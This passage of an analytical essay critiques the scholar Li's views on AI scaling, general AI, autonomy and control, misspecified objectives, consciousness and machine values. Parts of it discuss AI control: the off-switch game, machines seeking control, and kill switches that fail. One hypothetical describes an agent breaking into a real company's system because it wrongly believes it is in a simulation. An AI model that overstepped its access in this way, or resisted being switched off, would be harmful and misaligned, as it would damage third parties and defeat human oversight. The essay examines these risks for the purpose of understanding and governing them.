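Li also considers AI a "pre-paradigm" science, the philosopher Thomas Kuhn's term for a young field whose competing schools do not agree on its basic concepts, its methods or which problems are important. In a mature or "normal" science, researchers share a model of good work and spend their time on the puzzles it leaves open. Li acknowledges that the Transformer dominates deep learning, but points out that it does not play the same role in symbolic reasoning, causal learning or robotics. He suggests that AI might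 never mature in Kuhn's sense, because people stop calling a technique AI once they understand it well, as has already happened with databases and the recognition of printed characters.

Whether the field counts as normal science in Kuhn's sense depends on how broadly it is defined. Research on large models alone looks a lot like normal science, since thousands of people work on similar networks, compare them on the same tests and try to improve them step by step. They don't have a theory of why the networks work so well, but Kuhn thought a shared example of success could hold a field together without one.

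### DeepSeek and the ceiling on scaling

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that could compete with the best American ones at a much lower cost. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips for training large models, lost $589 billion in market value in a day. Li (2025), in *DeepSeek引发的AI发展路径思考* ("Thoughts on the path of AI development prompted by DeepSeek"), took this as proof that huge computing power was not the only way forward. DeepSeek's V3 model, on which R1 builds, has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion of them for each token, so it needs about one eighteenth of the arithmetic it would need if it used them all.

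Li wrote that the scaling law is a summary of a few years' experience at companies such as OpenAI, and a bet for investors, rather than a law like Newton's. His main objection was that steady improvement requires exponential growth in resources. In OpenAI's 2020 measurements, the prediction error fell roughly as C<sup>−0.05</sup>, where C is the amount of computation. At that rate, cutting the error by a tenth takes about eight times as much computation, and each further cut of a tenth multiplies the computation by eight again. Li had calculated in 2024 that if computation kept doubling every three months, it would grow a trillionfold in ten years, which he called impossible.

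Some of Li's evidence that AI can be cheap is weaker than it looks. He cited s1, a reasoning model that a Stanford group trained in 26 minutes for less than $50. But the group started from a finished model by Alibaba and trained it on the output of a Google model, and the $50 did not include the cost of either.

Li left open whether scaling had reached its limit. He headed one part of the January essay "The scaling law may have hit a ceiling", but he also compared the scaling law to Moore's law, whose end people had announced for years while chips kept improving. In the DeepSeek essay he wrote that there was no basis yet for calling scaling finished, but he thought the delay of GPT-5 might show that the effect of scaling was fading. OpenAI released GPT-5 that August.

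Better evidence came in November 2026 from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they estimated on their main measure that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. With other developers' models included, the factor fell to 1.4. Before METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the estimate.

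Even the lower figure is incompatible with a general ceiling on progress around the time Li wrote. His narrower claim, that size alone would bring less and less, may still be right. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the evaluators were confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain the acceleration. They tentatively estimated that help from AI itself accounted for about 80% of it. This fits Li's view that better methods can bring progress that more chips cannot. But it doesn't show that extra computation had stopped helping, since it could have contributed as much as before while the methods improved faster.

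### General AI and new knowledge

Li doesn't think AI will suddenly become general. "General" might mean able to solve every problem that people can solve, or every problem that a certain model, such as the Turing machine, can describe, or it might mean only that a system will attempt any problem it can perceive. Each of these kinds of generality is relative, and even people aren't general in an absolute sense. Li therefore advised developers not to worry about when general AI would arrive and to make fairly general systems useful in particular industries. This advice is sensible, but it's hard to reconcile with his 2024 forecast that "truly general" AI would take at least twenty more years, because without a definition nobody could tell whether the forecast had come true.

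In the DeepSeek essay, Li wrote that OpenAI builds a general model and then derives specialised ones from it, while DeepSeek combines specialised "experts" into a general model. This misdescribes the technique, known as mixture of experts. The experts are small parts of one network that train together on the same general text, and none starts out as a specialist in a field such as law or medicine. DeepSeek also used R1 to train smaller models, which is closer to the route Li attributed to OpenAI.

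Li was more definite about what large models lack. In January 2025 he wrote that because they predict from probabilities, they imitate existing knowledge and do not explore new knowledge in an original way. People can form a hypothesis when data are scarce or contradictory, and then test it by experiment. But earlier in the same essay he had written that large models were no longer parrots that merely store knowledge, and that they had formed a model of the world with some power to predict. If that is so, they could also work out things that nobody has written down.

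They have since done so in mathematics. In November 2026 OpenAI released AI solutions to what Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, calls the two big open problems in optimization. One of them concerns polyhedra, which are solids with flat faces in any number of dimensions, and the number of edges on the shortest path between the two corners that are farthest apart. For a cube this number is three, which equals its six faces minus its three dimensions. In 1957 Warren Hirsch proposed that it never exceeds the number of faces minus the number of dimensions. Francisco Santos found a counterexample in 2010, but it exceeded Hirsch's limit by only about 5%. Mathematicians then asked whether some polynomial in the numbers of faces and dimensions, such as the square of their product, always sets an upper limit. OpenAI's model proved that no such polynomial exists.

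The model can't have copied this answer, because experts had disagreed about what it would be and no one had a proof either way. *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* (Kalai, 2026) reports major AI-driven results in all areas of mathematics, so this result is not a single exception. Li's argument fails because a system that learns probabilities from existing text can still produce a chain of reasoning that appears nowhere in that text.

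The originality of such work is harder to judge. Verdugo (2026) obtained the proof in *The Strong Secretary Conjecture is True for Linear Matroids* in a conversation with ChatGPT-6 Astra. The problem is about choosing the best items from a sequence when each choice is final. Before the paper was ready, another team posted the same result with an essentially identical approach, so the idea may have followed easily from existing methods. On the Hirsch result, Faisal (2026) notes in *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint* that OpenAI has not disclosed how much its researchers steered the model.

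In both cases people had already posed a question that a proof could settle. A program called Lean checked the Hirsch proof. This is the guessing and checking that Li described in 2024, under the best possible conditions. Proving existing conjectures doesn't test the ability he thought was missing, which is to propose a new theory from poor data and find out by experiment whether it is true.

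## Control, consciousness and what Li thinks should be feared

Li had doubts about large models but did not want to slow their development. In the January 2025 essay, he called AI a disruptive technology and wrote that people must not miss the opportunity because they fear losing control. He wanted people to be "reasoned promoters" (理智的促进派) of AI rather than tide-watchers (观潮派), who wait to see what happens, or people who push for retreat (促退派). These labels go back to the late 1950s, when Mao Zedong and the party press used them against officials who thought that collectivisation and the Great Leap Forward were going too fast. The word "reasoned" is an important qualification because the Great Leap ended in famine.

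Zeng Yi, who directs a centre for AI ethics at the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, had come to the opposite conclusion. He signed the open letter of March 2023 that asked developers to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. He told Shen (2023), a reporter for the Shanghai newspaper *Wenhui Bao*, that large models could turn a potential risk into a real one within weeks, and that few of the companies rushing to build them explained how they would prevent harm. He thought a six-month pause would help but not be enough.

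Li's point about opportunity is a strong objection to a pause by one country but a weaker one to a pause by every country, since nobody would fall behind. He did not discuss whether all countries could agree to pause. Gong Ke, a former president of Nankai University, has taken a position close to Li's. In Xu Luyi's *对话龚克* (2026), an interview for the news outlet Caixin, he said that not developing AI was the greatest insecurity. He wanted "agile governance" and ethical rules that engineers build into their designs.

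### Autonomy against control

Li saw a conflict between explainability and autonomy in AI. People want systems they can explain, because only those seem safe and controllable, but they also want systems that act autonomously, because only those can adapt to complicated surroundings. He wrote that "autonomous" and "out of control" are almost synonyms, and that anyone who wants a truly autonomous system has to stop aiming for complete control.

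"Almost synonyms" is too strong. The owner of a delivery robot that picks its own route can't predict which streets it will take, but can still keep it off the motorway, limit its speed and stop it. Li's own answer relies on this difference between predicting a machine's actions and controlling them. He wanted limits on both autonomy and control, and no absolute demand for either.

He also doubted that a fully explained system could be intelligent. Whether he was right depends on what an explanation has to achieve. The programmers of Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997, understood how it searched for moves but could not predict which move it would play. Li thought the real aim of explanation was trust. If people can find suitable reasons for a machine's outputs, they can foresee when it will be unreliable. But a plausible reason found afterwards may not be the actual cause,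 and then it is a poor guide to the next case.

Where a system can't do much harm, Li was willing to use it first and watch what happens. He compared this with Chinese medicine, which is hard to explain but has been popular for thousands of years. The comparison weakens his argument, because watching protects people only from harm that appears quickly and that they can trace to its source. Some traditional remedies contain aristolochic acid, which destroys the kidneys and causes cancer. The damage can take years to appear, and doctors recognised the danger only in the 1990s, after women at a Belgian slimming clinic fell ill.

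Some harm also can't be undone. In October 2025 Li praised AI's ability to deal with what the planning theorists Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber called "wicked problems", which have no agreed definition. An attempt to solve one may permanently change the situation. He thought AI could be a powerful tool for political, economic and social management, where such problems are common. Using AI first and watching what happens is a bad rule in those areas, because the damage may be permanent.

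For the most dangerous kinds of autonomy, Li wanted explicit prohibitions and strong supervision, as with nuclear weapons and gene editing. He did not say which kinds he meant or who should decide. In both examples, regulators have something definite to look for. Nuclear inspectors can weigh uranium and count centrifuges. After He Jiankui announced in 2018 that twins had been born from embryos he had edited, a Chinese court sent him to prison, and the legislature later made it a crime to implant edited embryos. Autonomy in software is less definite because it comes in degrees, and a short program can turn a chatbot into an agent by letting it run commands and read the results.

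One limit of the kind Li wanted already existed. In November 2024, a month before Li submitted the essay, Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement covers only that decision, and neither country can inspect the other's command systems. China also registers AI services offered to the public, and Li counted more than 190 registered models by August 2024, but the registration review dealt mainly with what a model writes rather than what it may do on its own.

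Chinese scholars have since proposed ways to draw more lines:

- Weng Chunlu (2025), in *从二阶防控到四阶规避*, wants safety thresholds, plans for the worst case and backup systems, so as to prevent a "Chernobyl" of AI.
- *中國人工智能立法* (2026), an article on China's planned AI law, rejects rules built around a list of feared risks. Its author wants the law to match a system's abilities and intelligence to the task.
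- Wang and Zhang, in *The “Possibility” and “Oughtness” of AI Development*, recommend assessing projects in advance, adjusting the rules as the technology changes, and stopping at intervals to reconsider.

Weng's thresholds come closest to something an inspector could check. Given his career, Li probably expects the state to set them on the advice of experts, but a state that is also competing to lead in AI has a reason to set them leniently.

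### The wrong objective

A system can stay within every limit and still do harm if people give it the wrong goal. In the October 2025 essay, Li distinguished human reason from "machine rationality", the optimising of a given objective by a designed system. People also decide by experience, intuition, emotion and morality. A machine of this kind takes in information, estimates the state of its surroundings, and chooses the action a with the highest expected score:

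a* = argmax<sub>a</sub> E[U | a, information]

Here U is the measure of success that the designers chose, and E is the average over possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Li saw a risk that people may set U badly or that the machine may set its own objective. In either case, the machine might carry out a harmful task very efficiently.

Suppose a hospital has one operating theatre, ten operations of one hour each and one of ten hours, and asks a program to minimise the average wait. If the long operation goes first, the average is about 13 hours. If it goes last, the average is 5 hours, the lowest possible. The program will therefore put the long operation last, even if that patient is the most urgent case. This is the correct answer to the problem it was given, because U does not include urgency.

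Li called this the danger of AI that has only "instrumental rationality" (工具理性). The term comes from the sociologist Max Weber, who defined modernity as a combination of instrumental and value rationality, as Chen Yun explains in *AI时代的数智治理*. Instrumental rationality is the search for efficient ways to reach an end, while value rationality is commitment to something for its own sake. In computing, the worry dates back at least to 1960, when the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that people had better be sure the purpose they put into a machine is the one they really want.

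Li took his account of rational machines, and its name, the "standard model", from the standard textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig. In the edition he cites, however, they write that this model is probably wrong in the long run because it assumes that people can state their objective completely. They prefer a machine that is uncertain about what people want.

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell worked out one advantage of this in "The Off-Switch Game" (2016). Suppose a machine is considering an action that it thinks has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to its owner and a 40% chance of being worth −12. It has three options:

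- If it acts at once, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 12 = 1.2.
- If it switches itself off, the value is 0.
- If it waits for an owner who will allow a good action and switch it off before a bad one, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

So the machine does best to leave the off switch alone. If it were certain that the action was good, it would gain nothing by waiting, and it would lose something if the owner might stop it by mistake. The calculation assumes that the owner can usually tell good actions from bad ones, which becomes harder as machines take on work that people don't understand. Still, it gives a reason, missing from Li's account, for a machine to accept correction when its designers have got the objective wrong.

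### Replacing people

In the same essay Li wrote that AI should strengthen people, not replace them. He wanted researchers to choose which human abilities to imitate according to what people need, rather than imitate them all and so build "gravediggers of humanity" (人类掘墓者). But employers can replace people one task at a time, even if no one sets out to build a complete substitute for a human being.

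Li has treated jobs mostly as an opportunity. In the essay he submitted in December 2024, which he limited to technology, he cited Scale AI, an American company that employed hundreds of thousands of hourly workers to label and refine training data. He thought such "data factories" could create jobs in China, including skilled work in medicine and manufacturing. This may be true for a time, but a radiologist who labels scans is helping to train a program that reads them. Li also cited a forecast by the research firm Gartner that 60% of the data for AI in 2024 would be synthetic. If that share grows, there could be less data for people to label.

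Li cited an estimate that the expected income from AI fell $600 billion short of the spending on infrastructure, and wrote that a bubble had to burst before the industry reached steady growth. But he was sure that income would far exceed that sum in the long run.

Li dismissed predictions that AI would become a "silicon species" and replace or conquer humanity. In January 2025 he called the idea a guess or a belief without credible scientific support, and in October he called it science fiction that needed no great attention. Part of the idea deserves more attention than he gave it, although "species" is a poor word for software. AI already does some of the research that improves AI. Li noted that large models with the same structure might learn from each other by exchanging parameters directly. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, cites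 this as a main reason to expect machines to overtake people, since thousands of copies could each learn something different and then share it all.

### Unconscious intelligence

In *Where are the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence?*, Li (2026) argued that AI is not artificial consciousness, and that people should avoid phrases such as "endowing machines with consciousness" and "machine values". The danger he saw was "unconscious intelligence", meaning systems that human civilisation does not constrain and that can keep changing the real world without a "kill switch".

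A very simple program has already done something like this. In November 1988 Robert Morris, a student at Cornell University, released a program that copied itself from computer to computer over the internet. It checked whether a machine already had a copy, but one time in seven it copied itself regardless, so that administrators couldn't keep it out by faking a copy. Morris had set that rate far too high. Copies piled up and stalled thousands of machines, and the overloaded network delayed a message explaining how to stop them.

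An AI agent could cause trouble because of a mistake about where it is running. Suppose testers ask an agent to break into a computer inside a simulation but have left the simulation connected to the internet. The agent could then break into a real company's system, and the testers would see no reason to stop it because they would believe the break-in was simulated.

*Here’s Why AI May Be Extremely Dangerous* argued before Li did that AI can be dangerous without being conscious. It appeared in 2023 in *Scientific American*, a magazine Li used to recommend to contributors. The article was about systems that rapidly improve themselves, while Li's description also covers systems that never improve, as long as they keep acting and nobody can stop them.

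Li also wrote in the essay that almost all AI research remains within the framework of computation, and that until someone breaks through its boundaries, the core method will be "simulating non-computation with computation". He seems to mean that a program can imitate the results of things that are not computations, such as feeling or intuition, as when a model writes what a grieving person might write but does not grieve.

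"Non-computation" could also mean problems that no algorithm can solve. The best known is determining, for every program, whether it will ever stop. Suppose a program H could do this. Someone could then write a program D that applies H to D itself, runs forever if H predicts that D will stop, and stops if H predicts that D will run forever. H is wrong either way, so it can't exist. An ordinary program can still often guess correctly by running another program for a million steps and predicting that it will never stop if it hasn't stopped by then.

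This second sense doesn't distinguish machines from people. In *The Boundary of Determinism*, an essay in the same issue, Wang (2026) traces the result to self-reference, as when D uses H on itself, and considers it a limit of human deterministic thinking too. The result still matters for control, because a similar proof shows that no program can tell for every other program whether it will ever take some forbidden action. Developers can guarantee that a system will never take such an action only if they have kept the system simple enough to check.

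That is a good argument for more "bounded intelligence", which Li (2026) called for in *Is Artificial General Intelligence the Main Direction for the Development of AI?*. He made "trustworthy and usable AI" the main goal, in place of general AI built from language models, but he also proposed developing general AI in data centres alongside specialised systems. Operators can cut the power to a data centre, but this helps only if they notice the problem in time and the model has not already acted on computers elsewhere.

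### Consciousness and "machine values"

Li's claim that AI is not conscious is harder to settle. *人工意识* (Lin Zuoquan, 2025) describes consciousness as awareness of oneself and one's surroundings, together with subjective experience, such as the sourness of a lemon. Lin reports that in some surveys the public generally thought chatbots were conscious, while experts generally thought they were not.

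Hinton disagrees with most of those experts. In January 2025 the broadcaster Andrew Marr asked him whether he thought consciousness had perhaps already arrived inside AI, and he answered, "Yes, I do." He argues that a person would surely still be conscious if one of their brain cells were replaced by a device that responds to signals in exactly the same way. By the same argument, if the other cells were replaced one by one, consciousness would not disappear at any obvious point.

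This argument relies on functionalism, the view that what makes something a mental state is what it does, not what it is made of. Wang and Ma use the same view in *From a Homo-intelligence Society to a Hetero-intelligence Society* to argue that AI could have features of consciousness. If they are right, the fact that AI runs on silicon does not rule out consciousness. But Hinton's example is a working copy of a brain, and a language model is not one, so the argument leaves open whether a language model does whatever produces consciousness in the brain.

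Huang Tiejun, who chairs the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, looks at behaviour instead. In Zhidongxi's *70分钟深度对话黄铁军* (2026), he said that consciousness in the narrow human sense had not appeared, but that AI already responded as if it were conscious. This would not impress Li, who regards the Turing test as a measure of how easily people are fooled. A model trained on human writing will describe feelings whether it has any or not. Li Deyi's *钟表不懂时间，AI没有意识* (2026) compares AI to a clock, which does not understand time. The comparison shows that a machine can do a task well without understanding it, but it does not show that AI understands as little as a clock does.

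Li's warning holds on either view. Hinton, too, fears machines that seek control because control helps them reach almost any goal, and they would not need feelings to seek it. If a machine were conscious, people would owe it some consideration before using the kill switch. Even a mistaken belief that a machine suffers could make its operators hesitate, which is a practical reason to follow Li's advice about language.

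The advice works less well for "machine values". Suppose a developer trains a model to refuse requests for fake invoices, and a user then asks it for a fake prescription. A model that has learned only to recognise invoices may well write the prescription, while one that has learned something more like honesty will probably refuse. Describing what a model has learned as values can therefore help developers predict how it will behave in new situations. A model can have values in this sense without being conscious, and Li's own warning about badly set objectives is about such values.

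He wanted AI to be a system that extends the will of human society, and not another mind independent of people. Society may not have a single will to extend, however. Suppose three groups of equal size rank privacy, safety and growth as follows:

| Group | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Privacy | Safety | Growth |
| B | Safety | Growth | Privacy |
| C | Growth | Privacy | Safety |

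Two groups out of three prefer privacy to safety, two prefer safety to growth, and two prefer growth to privacy. The majority's preferences are circular, so they give a designer no consistent objective. In practice, the company or government that runs the system will have to choose one.

AI may also shape human values. Sun and Wang, in *Reconstruction of the AI Governance Paradigm*, call this "reverse value alignment" and describe it as starting with deception, continuing as people hand over decisions, and ending in a kind of colonisation. They conclude that people should treat AI as a second subject alongside humanity, whereas Li rejects the idea of AI as an independent mind. Their diagnosis doesn't depend on that conclusion, because a system without a mind can still change what people believe. If enough people form their opinions in conversation with AI, it will have partly shaped the human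 will that Li wants it to extend.
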